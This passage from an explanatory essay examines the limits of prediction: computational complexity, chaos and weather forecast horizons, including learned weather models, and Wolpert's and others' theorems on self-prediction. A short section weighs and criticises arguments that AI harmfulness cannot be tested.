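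The learned models also depend on the physics models that take more computing to run. ECMWF reconstructed the past weather in their training data by combining old observations with a physics model, and each day's forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that also combines observations with a physics model. The training data also covers decades of days, and the atmosphere obeys the same laws on all of them. None of this shows that the atmosphere is computationally reducible in Zwirn's sense, and making a forecast with less computing doesn't by itself remove the limit that chaos puts on how far ahead it can reach.

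### The branching of possible futures

A weather forecaster predicts one system that doesn't react to her, while a planner has to compare many futures, one for each combination of what she might do and how others might respond.

If there are b possibilities at every turn, there are bᵈ sequences of d turns. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, sequences. A computer that checks a billion sequences per second needs 32 days to do this. Looking twelve moves ahead takes it 107 years. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two moves further in the same time.

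In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) uses this kind of growth to argue against the idea that AI systems might improve themselves without limit. He writes that even exponentially improving computers cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, made a similar argument using chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required grows steeply with their size.

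In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern describes an argument and thinks that every step of it is doubtful or false. According to the argument, most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to classes of problem that are solvable only when they are small, so the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, gain only slightly more from them, and change the world only slightly.

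His main objection is that the proofs concern exact answers in the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. The number of possible routes grows extremely fast as cities are added, and no known method is fast for every list. But by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. They didn't have to examine every route, and a difference that small wouldn't matter to a delivery company.

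Chess programs also drop unpromising moves early and estimate the value of positions they can't follow to the end, instead of examining every sequence of moves. They have been beating world champions since 1997. Naam gave protein folding as an example of a hard problem, and its exact physics is intractable to compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned from known examples to predict the final shape of many proteins without simulating how they fold.

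Gwern also points out that complexity theory ignores constant factors, meaning differences in speed that stay the same however large the problem is. Two agents can face the same steep growth in work while one of them runs a thousand times faster, and he suggests that this could let it handle problems twice or ten times as large. Whether it does depends on how quickly the work grows. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a thousandfold speedup allows a problem about 32 times as large. If the work doubles with every added item, the same speedup allows only ten more items. This reply is therefore weakest for exponential problems, which the complexity argument relies on. For those problems, the case against the argument rests mainly on approximation.

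He also replies that an agent can change the problem. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can manage if someone paints lines on the floor. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture on the weather that John von Neumann gave around 1950. In Dyson's paraphrase, von Neumann promised that people would predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Weather forecasts have become much better since then, but people still have almost no control over the weather, so changing the problem isn't always possible.

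The last links of the chain, from small advantages to small consequences, fail most clearly in competition. Gwern's example is a chess program rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, which can expect to score about 94% in a single game and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. (He treats the 94% as a chance of winning, although part of that score would come from draws, but the advantage does grow with the length of the match.)

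### What stays hard

Walsh concedes that AI researchers routinely use rules of thumb on problems that are intractable in the worst case, but he replies that rules of thumb have limits too, which mathematicians have proved for some problems. One such problem is to meet as many conditions as possible on a long list, where each condition names three different yes-or-no choices and is met if at least one of them goes the right way. Making every choice by coin toss meets seven eighths of the conditions on average. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can guarantee to do noticeably better on every list, even among lists whose conditions can all be met at once. This limit applies to the worst case, and the lists that arise in practice are usually easier.

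Approximation also doesn't help when only an exact answer works. A guess at an encryption key that gets 99% of the digits right won't decrypt the message, and cryptographers design ciphers so that keys are hard to find in typical cases, not just in the worst case. Gwern replies that attackers rarely need to break the cipher. He lists ways the US National Security Agency has got around good encryption: tampering with computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software. Breaking the cipher is still hard, but encryption may protect less than that difficulty suggests.

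Learned shortcuts also fail when there are too few examples to train on. ECMWF could train on decades of weather data, and AlphaFold 2 on a large public archive of protein structures. Nobody has a comparable archive of political crises, let alone of how governments respond to a new kind of machine. A planner can still reason from loosely similar cases, but she has no long record to test her shortcut against.

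A method that works well on average can do badly when an opponent chooses the cases with the method in mind. Quicksort, a popular method for sorting a list, is usually fast, but Gwern notes that an attacker who can choose the list can force it into its slowest case. Nobody arranges the atmosphere or the locations of 1.9 million cities to defeat a method, but a person who understands how a planner thinks can create situations it handles badly.

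## Chaos and the horizon of forecasts

Unlimited computing power would not remove errors in measuring the present. In a chaotic system, those errors grow until the forecast is useless. A short formula gives the time this takes.

### What better measurement buys

Let d be the error in the starting measurement and k the rate at which errors grow. After a time t, the error is

d × e^(kt)

Let D be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stays usable until d × e^(kt) = D. Dividing by d and taking logarithms gives

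t = (1/k) ln(D/d)

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every day, so k = ln 2, or about 0.69 per day, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 10 degrees.

| Error at the start (degrees) | Usable forecast (days) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 0.001 | 13.3 |
| 0.0001 | 16.6 |
| 0.00000001 | 29.9 |

Each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by a fixed time, (ln 10)/k, which is 3.3 days here. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Going from a ten-day forecast to a twenty-day one requires instruments a thousand times as precise, and going from twenty days to forty requires a further millionfold improvement.

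A larger computer doesn't lift this limit, because k depends on the atmosphere, D on the user's needs and d on the instruments. Computing helps a little with d, because weather centres need it to estimate the present state from their observations, and keeping more digits reduces rounding error. But calculation can't recover what the instruments didn't record. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) explained that if observations can't show which of several starting states is the true one, a forecaster has no basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

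### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts that needs only simple geometry. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. A ball bounces between them without losing speed, and the task is to predict its path.

Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly to one side of a disk's centre. Let b be the sideways distance between its line of travel and the centre. It then hits the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, where b = R sin θ. Now launch a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side:

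1. The second ball hits the disk at a slightly different angle. The difference is dθ = db/(R cos θ).
2. A bounce doubles this difference, so the two balls leave in directions 2dθ apart.
3. They travel at least a distance L to the next disk. By then they are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals 2L db/(R cos θ).
4. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new gap is at least (2L/R) db. With these measurements, that is 5 db.

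The error therefore grows at least fivefold per bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, 12 bounces multiply it by 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk dead centre, the other can miss it.

In the horizon formula, k is ln 5 per bounce, so each tenfold gain in precision adds 1.4 bounces to the forecast. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine.

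Most of Heninger's idealisations make the ball easier to predict than a real one. He assumes that the player knows its velocity exactly, that the disks are perfectly round, and that the board has no slope or friction. But he also treats the ball as a point, which makes it harder to predict. A real pinball is about 2.7 cm wide, so its centre turns back 1.35 cm before it reaches a disk. The centre therefore moves like a point bouncing between disks of radius 3.35 cm that are 2.3 cm apart. With this correction, errors grow by a factor of at least about three per bounce, and a player who starts with an atom-sized error can predict up to about 18 bounces instead of 12.

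Heninger also writes that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom, which is wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. The principle requires the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum to be at least ħ/2. If an 80-gram ball is placed to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, its speed need only be uncertain by about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. If the ball moves at one metre per second, the best compromise between the two uncertainties is a starting error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 17 million times smaller than an atom. Rough surfaces and vibrating atoms would limit the precision long before the uncertainty principle did.

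At fivefold growth, the extra precision from correcting the mistake adds only ten bounces, so the quantum limit is about 22 bounces instead of 12. Better engineering can't extend this limit, because quantum theory sets a minimum for d. Treating the ball as a quantum wave doesn't extend it either. Heninger explains that the centre of the wave follows the ordinary path while its width grows at the same exponential rate, until the wave covers the whole board. The theory then gives a probability for each place the ball might be, and no calculation can show where the player will find it.

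All this concerns prediction, not scoring. Heninger notes that professional players mostly keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the board.

### Lorenz's stronger claim

According to the formula, a forecaster can push the horizon as far away as she likes by improving her instruments, though at increasing expense. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) argued that this may be false for fluids such as the atmosphere. He proposed that some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems", because their horizon has a fixed limit however small the initial error is. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) argues that this limit is what Lorenz meant by "the butterfly effect", a phrase most people now use for ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

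The claim depends on how errors spread between eddies of different sizes. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster. An error about a gust can spoil the forecast of nearby gusts within minutes, of a thunderstorm within hours, and of a whole weather system within days. Detecting eddies half as wide extends the forecast only by the time an error takes to spread from the smaller eddies to the larger ones, and that time shrinks with each halving.

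In the standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of an eddy multiplies this time by about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest step takes five days. The total is then

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 13.5 days

The sum never passes 13.5 days, even with infinitely many steps. In the horizon formula, k therefore increases as d shrinks, which cancels the benefit of better measurement.

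The result depends on how much of the fluid's energy is in small eddies. If the energy falls off steeply enough towards small sizes, errors no longer grow faster in smaller eddies, and the forecast horizon can be unlimited. In real air, friction also smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, but this makes no practical difference because nobody will ever measure the whole atmosphere at that scale.

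*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that researchers widely accept Lorenz's theory but are less happy with the model behind it. Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution in which small eddies are fairly strong. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reaches the opposite conclusion for two-dimensional flow, that interactions among many variables can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

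Small eddies may also not be the main problem in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting errors in simulations of two winter storms were largest in the broadest weather patterns. They suggest that regional forecasts may often fail because of these errors, and not only because errors spread upwards from the smallest scales.

### How far ahead weather forecasts can reach

Lorenz pointed out that the theory doesn't give the rate at which forecasts get worse. Meteorologists have to estimate it by experiment, using simulations because they can't rerun the real atmosphere.

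Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, used ECMWF's main physics model on its 9 km grid. For each of six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, they ran ten 20-day simulations with starting states that differed by as much as the errors in current measurements. They then repeated the simulations with differences a tenth as large. They treated the model as perfect, so only the starting differences could make the simulations diverge.

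With errors of the current size, the runs took 10 to 12 days to differ as much as randomly chosen weather for the season. With errors a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. In one example, the original forecast and a nearly identical copy both started on 24 December. By day 15, the copy predicted extreme cold over most of the United States, where the weather turned out normal to slightly warm. Neither run predicted the cold spell that reached northern Europe.

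In practice, forecasts of midlatitude weather are useful for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. Zhang and colleagues conclude that starting measurements ten times as accurate would add up to five days. Smaller weather features have shorter limits:

| Width of the weather feature | Limit with near-perfect measurements |
|---|---|
| Under 200 km | Less than 3 days |
| Under 400 km | Less than 5 days |
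| Under 1,000 km | Less than 10 days |

A second tenfold improvement would add far less than the first. Zhang and colleagues fitted their results to an equation for the error ε, measured as a fraction of its largest possible value:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

The term αε is ordinary exponential growth. The constant β stands for errors that keep arriving from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, and the factor (1 − ε) slows the growth as the error nears its maximum. If β were zero, a small enough starting error would give any horizon one liked. With β above zero, even a forecast that starts with no error at all reaches an error of ε after

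t = [1/(α + β)] × ln[(αε + β) / (β(1 − ε))]

The forecast horizon is finite, as Lorenz claimed. When Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ into the equation, the curve hardly moved. They estimate that further improvements in measurement might extend the horizon by only hours or even minutes. This estimate is an extrapolation, since they never ran the model with errors so small.

The estimate also depends on errors growing in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. A pair of runs on a US model with a 3 km grid showed similar error growth, which supports the estimate, but limited computing resources allowed only one pair. Zhang and colleagues think finer models would probably show faster growth at small scales, in which case their two-week limit is slightly optimistic.

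### Starting states chosen with hindsight

A later result from a learned weather model seems to break the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather in six-hour steps. They ran a forecast from the standard record of the atmosphere at a moment in 2020 and compared it with what had happened. They worked backwards through the network to calculate how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted all the numbers slightly to reduce it. After repeating this hundreds of times, they had a starting state from which GraphCast's forecast closely matched the real weather.

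They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of the year. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they matched the forecasts to 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed above the usual threshold of usefulness for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because finding each starting state required data on the weather that followed. Chaos even helps with this kind of search. Suppose someone films a pinball for 12 bounces with a camera accurate to a millimetre. Each bounce magnifies differences in the starting position, so someone with a perfect model of the board could use the film to work out where the ball started to within a few trillionths of a metre, which is far more precise than the camera could have measured at launch. Vonich and Hakim claim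 that such starting states exist, and that the atmosphere is therefore probably predictable at large scales for longer than two weeks, but they do not claim to have a method for real-time forecasts.

This would follow if the adjustments had corrected errors in the weather record, but they could also have made up for flaws in GraphCast. To find out, Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. At four days, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. This is partly because Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted data, but much of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast.

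Vonich and Hakim's next experiment weakened the claim further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, again with hindsight and separately for each of 36 dates. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced it by 87%. If changing the model works about as well as changing the starting state, a good fit to past weather doesn't show that the adjusted starting state is closer to the truth.

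Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this restriction, the new starting states alone removed 31% of GraphCast's error, down from 79%, while Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the correction therefore carries over between models, though the two models could share the same errors. They now say they are less sure that their 30-day result suggests a longer limit on predicting the atmosphere itself, because they can't tell how much of the improvement is real correction and how much is overfitting.

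### Learned models and small errors

There is another reason for caution about using learned models to find the limit. In a physics model, very small errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such rapid growth in the learned models they tested in the usual way. Errors in these models still grow exponentially, as in ordinary chaos, but they grow at the same rate whatever their size, so the models lack Lorenz's stronger effect.

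Hassanzadeh and colleagues blame the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a toy model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. When the training data included all the variables at every time step, small errors grew rapidly, as they do in the true equations. Errors did not grow rapidly in networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals, and these networks' forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times as accurate.

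The published versions of Pangu-Weather show the same trade-off. The version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version comes closer to showing the butterfly effect but gives useful forecasts for only 2 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse data let a network learn the average effect of small motions without also taking on their fast-growing errors.

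Researchers have also trained neural networks to run the weather backwards, and one of them gave useful estimates of past weather up to 6.5 days back. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction in reverse magnifies every small error. The networks have evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer learned models that produce probabilities. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should. They also report that learned models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The clearest evidence comes from NeuralGCM, whose forecasts differed too little from one another at a scale of about 400 km, a shortfall that persisted. The other three models started with differences near the maximum at that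 scale, so there was little early growth to check. The test was also limited to forecasts starting from a single date in June 2021.

Meteorologists disagree about what the missing growth means. If the physics models are right, learned models leave out the process that limits forecasts, and experiments with them can't show where the limit is. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, so a model without the early burst of error growth might be closer to the truth. They noted that they had compared their forecasts with real weather rather than with another run of the same model, but their later work weakened this reply by raising the problem of overfitting. For now, the physics simulations are better evidence about the limit, and they put it at about two weeks for the weather at a particular place and time.

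### What can still be forecast

Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can still predict a lot about averages, ranges and frequencies. For example, suppose we start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4x(1 − x). Small errors double at each step on average, so a starting error of one in a million ruins the forecast after about 20 steps. But for almost every starting value, the long-run average of x is one half, and x is below one quarter exactly one third of the time. We can therefore correctly forecast a one-third probability that x will be below one quarter at step 1,000, without measuring the starting value precisely.

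Climate is the same kind of forecast. Records show how often it rains in Paris in July, how hot it usually gets and how much both vary, though nobody can say whether it will rain there on 14 July 2040. Forecasts that average many runs fall between weather and climate. Averaging cancels out some of the random error, and Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that such forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days.

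Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which even the statistics are hard to predict. A multistable system can settle into different long-term patterns depending on how it starts. In some climate models, the same planet with the same sunlight can stay either mostly frozen or mostly free of ice. In a non-stationary system, the averages and frequencies change unpredictably over time, so past records become a poor guide to future behavior.

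Heninger and Johnson say that reliable forecasts of the statistics are impossible in these cases. That seems too strong for many multistable systems. Someone on an ice-free planet can see which pattern the planet is in, and can rely on that pattern's statistics unless the planet is close to tipping into the other one. Statistics can also shift for reasons that forecasters understand. For example, climate scientists can estimate how greenhouse gases are changing the frequency of heatwaves. Shifts that grow out of tiny, unmeasured differences are harder to forecast, but even then some regularities can survive, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small eddies.

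### Brains and societies

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos in the brain probably makes people unpredictable in some ways, and so harder to manipulate. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons, and neurons in the sense organs of living animals can all behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. They also find it plausible that some human abilities depend on the brain magnifying atomic-scale uncertainty.

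The evidence about neurons falls short of establishing either claim. A brain might average over many neurons, just as air pressure averages over many molecules. Heninger and Johnson raise this possibility, asking whether errors stop growing at some level between the atom and the whole brain. They don't know, and they also leave open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

Everyday behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Most adults asked for seven times eight will say 56, however their neurons are firing. Which number they will pick between one and a hundred is much harder to guess, but that could be because the observer knows too little about them rather than because of chaos. To work out a forecast horizon for a person, a forecaster would need to know how fast small differences grow in a whole working brain, and nobody has measured that.

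Heninger and Johnson also argue that chaos could make it far harder, or even impossible, to simulate a particular person's brain on an ordinary computer. A practical simulation has to coarse-grain each neuron. They say that if a neuron's chaos is multistable or non-stationary, no coarse-grained version is good enough, and the programmer may have to simulate proteins or even atoms.

How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. A simulation that has to predict what someone will do next Tuesday faces the same horizon as a weather forecast. If it only has to behave as that person typically does, it needs to get the statistics of their behavior right, as a climate model does for weather. Two perfect copies of a chaotic brain would also diverge after slightly different experiences, but both would still behave like the same person.

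Even less is known about societies. Meteorologists can estimate how fast errors grow because they have good equations for the atmosphere and can rerun a simulation from almost the same start. Nobody has equations that good for a country, and nobody can rerun its history. Some totals, such as the number of births in a year, change slowly enough to forecast well, but single events can depend on very small details. In June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to the man who then shot the archduke, and the First World War began within weeks. Historians still argue about whether war would have come anyway. Even if the war did depend on that wrong turn, one case isn't enough to estimate how fast errors grow, and without that rate nobody can calculate whether the horizon for political forecasts is a week or a decade.

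## Why no predictor inside the world can be right about everything

Even in a world without chaos, a machine with unlimited computing power and perfect measurements couldn't correctly answer the question "Will your next answer be no?"

If the machine answers "yes", it is wrong, because it didn't answer "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong again, because "no" is what it answered. Staying silent avoids the mistake, but the machine still can't give the correct answer, which is "no" while it stays silent and becomes "yes" as soon as it says "no".

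Banning questions about the machine's own answers would not remove the problem, because a question about where the particles of the universe will be at noon can pose the same problem. Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that every predictor inside the world faces a question of this kind.

### A device as two functions

Wolpert starts with the set U of all possible histories of the universe. Each history u covers all of time and obeys the laws of physics. Because the predictor is part of the universe, the history settles what question someone puts to it and what it answers. A device is therefore just a pair of functions on U:

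- X(u) is its setup in history u, including the question, the program and any data
- Y(u) is its answer in history u, either yes or no

The only requirement is that each answer occurs in at least one history. Let Γ(u) be the thing we want to know, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, it has a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ

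For every question of the form "Will the weather be γ?", some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a minimal example with three histories. With weather filled in, it looks like this:

| History | Setup | Answer | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | rain |
| b | 2 | no | rain |
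| c | 1 | no | dry |

With setup 1, the device correctly answers "Will it rain?" in both histories where that setup occurs. With setup 2, it correctly answers "Will it be dry?" in history b, the only one where that setup occurs. The device therefore infers the weather, though with setup 2 it could always answer "no". Wolpert deliberately counts answers that are right by accident, so a device that fails this lenient test would also fail a stricter one.

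The proof that every device fails on something takes a few lines. Let Γ be the device's own answer, Y. To infer Y, the device needs a setup for the question "Is Y no?". In every history with that setup, it must be true that

Y(u) = yes exactly when Y(u) = no

No history satisfies this, and every setup occurs in at least one history. So no device can infer its own answer.

The question doesn't have to mention the computer that answers it. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and a computer has to give an answer at 11 a.m. Let V be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon, according to the laws of physics, if the computer displays "yes" at 11. The computer is asked, "Will the universe be outside V at noon?" This question is about the positions and speeds of particles, but either answer is wrong, because the universe will be inside V if the computer displays "yes" and outside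 V if it displays "no".

Typing the correct answer into the computer beforehand wouldn't help, because the stored word could be correct only if the computer then displayed the other one. Adding a second computer to answer the questions the first can't wouldn't help either, because the two together form a new device with a question of its own that it can't answer.

The proof would hold even in a universe with only a few possible states, and it does not rely on chaos or quantum theory. It also covers machines more powerful than any Turing machine. Unlike the counting argument about a memory too small to describe its surroundings, it applies even to a device that has to get only a single bit right. Because the definitions don't involve time, the same limit applies to instruments that observe the present and to records of the past. Wolpert's program that eventually describes its whole universe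 does not contradict the proof, because it never has to describe its own final answer.

### Two devices in one universe

One device might still predict another, but two devices can't both always predict each other correctly. Suppose someone asks Bob, "Will Alice answer yes?" and asks Alice, "Will Bob answer no?" Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.

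Wolpert proved from this that two devices can't infer each other if they are "distinguishable", meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. This condition guarantees a history in which Bob and Alice face the two clashing questions at once. If setting up Bob limits how anyone can set up Alice, the clash may never happen, and each may be able to infer the other. The theorem allows Alice to infer Bob as long as Bob can't infer Alice. Three devices can form a circle in which each infers the next, provided some combination of their three setups never occurs.

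Strong inference is a more demanding ability, similar to one computer running another's programs. A device strongly infers a second device if it can force the second into any setup and also correctly answer either question about the second's answer. Wolpert proved that no two devices can strongly infer each other. The devices need not be distinguishable for this to hold, because each could force the other into the setup that produces the clash.

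He calls a device universal if it can strongly infer every other device, and infer every other quantity, under consideration. A universe can contain at most one universal device, and may contain none. If the quantities include every function of the universe's history, they include the device's own answer, and the first theorem rules out a universal device. The earlier paper's abstract states the limit of one device more loosely, as one "strong inference device" per universe.

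These theorems simplify an older result, published in a physics journal in 2001. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, Wolpert proved that no computer can be guaranteed to correctly predict the future of every physical system outside it before that future happens, even when given a description of the system. He assumes that the universe could contain two such computers, so the result applies to any computer that doesn't prevent an equally powerful one from existing elsewhere. It holds even for infinitely fast computers. It also covers human beings, so Wolpert notes that people are certain to be wrong sometimes too.

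The theorem rules out only a computer that can predict every system in advance and never fail. Some events can still be predicted before they happen, as eclipse forecasts show.

### Dropping the guarantee

This limit depends largely on requiring that the answer be certain to be right. Wolpert also studied devices that are only probably right. He scores a device +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing by coin toss averages 0. For each question he takes the best average score that any setup achieves, then averages those scores over the questions.

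On this measure, two distinguishable devices can infer each other almost perfectly. In his example, the clashing setups rarely occur together. The probability that they do can be arbitrarily small, but not zero. If each of the six unlikely histories has a probability of 0.001, both devices score 0.998, which means they answer correctly about 99.9% of the time.

The limit becomes significant again if the setups are statistically independent. If each device has two setups and all four combinations are equally likely, the product of the two scores can't exceed 1/4. Devices that do equally well can then each score at most 1/2, which means being right three times out of four. So two rivals who choose their questions independently can't both predict each other extremely well, though two machines can if their questions rarely clash.

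### The agent who does the opposite

Long before Wolpert's proofs, the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even under the classical laws of motion, no calculating machine could fully predict its own future. One difficulty is that a machine's description of itself goes out of date while the machine is producing it. The present can fix the future even if nobody inside the world can work out what it will be, so Popper went too far when he concluded that classical physics is indeterministic in an important sense.

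*On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), by the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, considers what happens when a person is shown a prediction of their own choice. Suppose a scientist knows the complete state of your brain and writes down what you will choose for dinner. If you read the note and believe it, your brain changes, and the scientist's data no longer describe it. The scientist might allow for this change and write a note that will be correct if you believe it. But MacKay pointed out that this note is correct only if you believe it, so you would not be mistaken to disbelieve it. He thought your choice was therefore undetermined for you, even if it was fully determined for an observer who kept the prediction from you.

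Some writers have made the stronger claim that a prediction about someone can't account for the effect of their learning it. Wolpert replies that engineers routinely refute this by building control systems that plan for how they will respond to information they haven't received yet.

Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) tries to show that a person can defeat a prediction even when it is kept secret from him. It describes someone whose strongest wish is to prove predictions wrong. The predictor hides its forecast, but this contrarian has the same data, the same laws and the same ability to calculate, so he works out the forecast for himself and then does the opposite.

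David Lewis and Jane Richardson found the gap in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). The predictor has to calculate what the contrarian will do, which includes the contrarian's own calculation. The contrarian has to calculate what the predictor will conclude, which includes the predictor's calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that copying a rival's calculation and then using the result takes at least one step more than the rival takes. If the predictor finishes in P steps and the contrarian in C steps, then

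P ≥ C + 1 and C ≥ P + 1

For any contrarian, there might be a predictor with enough time to predict what it will do. For any predictor, there might also be a contrarian with enough time to work out the prediction and defy it. But the two can't both have enough time against each other, and Scriven's argument assumes that they can.

When a predictor faces a contrarian, the side that can calculate more has the advantage. A fast enough AI system could in principle predict a human contrarian who runs out of time before working out which prediction to defy. But the contrarian can simply decide by tossing a coin, and the predictor would then have to predict the toss.

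Lewis and Richardson's reply doesn't apply if the predictor announces its forecast, since the contrarian then has nothing to calculate. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), Jenann Ismael makes this point with a simple device, a lamp wired to a display so that the lamp goes on when the display predicts "off" and stays off when the display predicts "on". No intelligence can put a correct prediction on that display, however much it knows and even if the world is deterministic. This is consistent with determinism, which means that the *whole* state of the world, including the display, fixes what the lamp does.

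Victor Gijsbers, in *The Paradox of Predictability* (2021), connects the puzzle to Turing's theorem that no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. The proof also uses a contrarian. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. This explains Scriven's calculating contrarian very well. But the lamp needs hardly any computation, and Wolpert's theorems hold even for machines that could solve Turing's problem. In all these cases, the outcome depends on the prediction and contradicts it.

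### How much the theorems rule out

Each predictor has at least one question that it isn't guaranteed to answer correctly. The proofs don't show that such questions are common or that anyone would care about them. The largest number of them that Wolpert establishes is three. If one device can infer a second, the two are distinguishable, and their answers neither always match nor always differ, there are at least three yes-or-no facts that the second can't infer.

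He also proved that for any quantity with three or more possible values, some device can infer it, but the device in the proof has a different setup for every possible history of the universe, and nobody could build it. More usefully, he points out that the limits are "often … not relevant", because people usually want a device that answers a particular set of questions. For example, a weather centre doesn't need a computer that can predict its own display.

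The theorems apply to people as much as to machines. On their own, they can't show that an AI system would fail at a task people can do, and they don't rule out a predictor much better than people.

A similar argument in the other direction says that people can't predict AI systems. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe to run, because a program could be written to harm people exactly when some other program stops. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the same reasoning would show that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

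They then offer an argument about particular systems:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a simple test could predict whether a sufficiently intelligent system will do harm, the system could run the test on itself, and so predict the result of its deliberations about harmful actions.
3. So no such test exists.

They admit that they have no proof of the first premise from first principles. Wolpert's theorem doesn't prove it either, because it shows that a device fails on some question about itself, whereas the premise has to cover every deliberation that might lead to harm. It is also possible to rule out an option without predicting the full decision. A cook who hasn't decided what to serve can still be certain that she won't poison her guests. If a system never considers harming people as an option, it has no deliberation about harm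 for the test to cut short.

### Hiding the answer

The simplest way to predict a contrarian correctly is to keep the forecast from him. A prediction in a sealed envelope can be accurate as long as he can't see it or work it out in time. A forecaster can just as easily predict Ismael's lamp by writing the answer in a notebook instead of showing it on the display.

Sealing the answer in an envelope doesn't help a machine with a question about its own answer, because giving the answer is the event it has to predict. But a second machine can answer that question if nothing it does affects the first. Hiding a forecast also makes it less useful, since the people most affected by it are often the ones who need to see it.

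### Answering at random

A predictor can also answer with probabilities. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how this could let programs predict one another without contradiction. The paper uses "oracle" in the sense it has in the theory of computation, where it means an imaginary black box that a program can consult, not an AI system.

A program M can toss coins and consult the oracle, and it outputs 0 or 1. The oracle takes questions of the form "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" It is reflective if it follows these rules:

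- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
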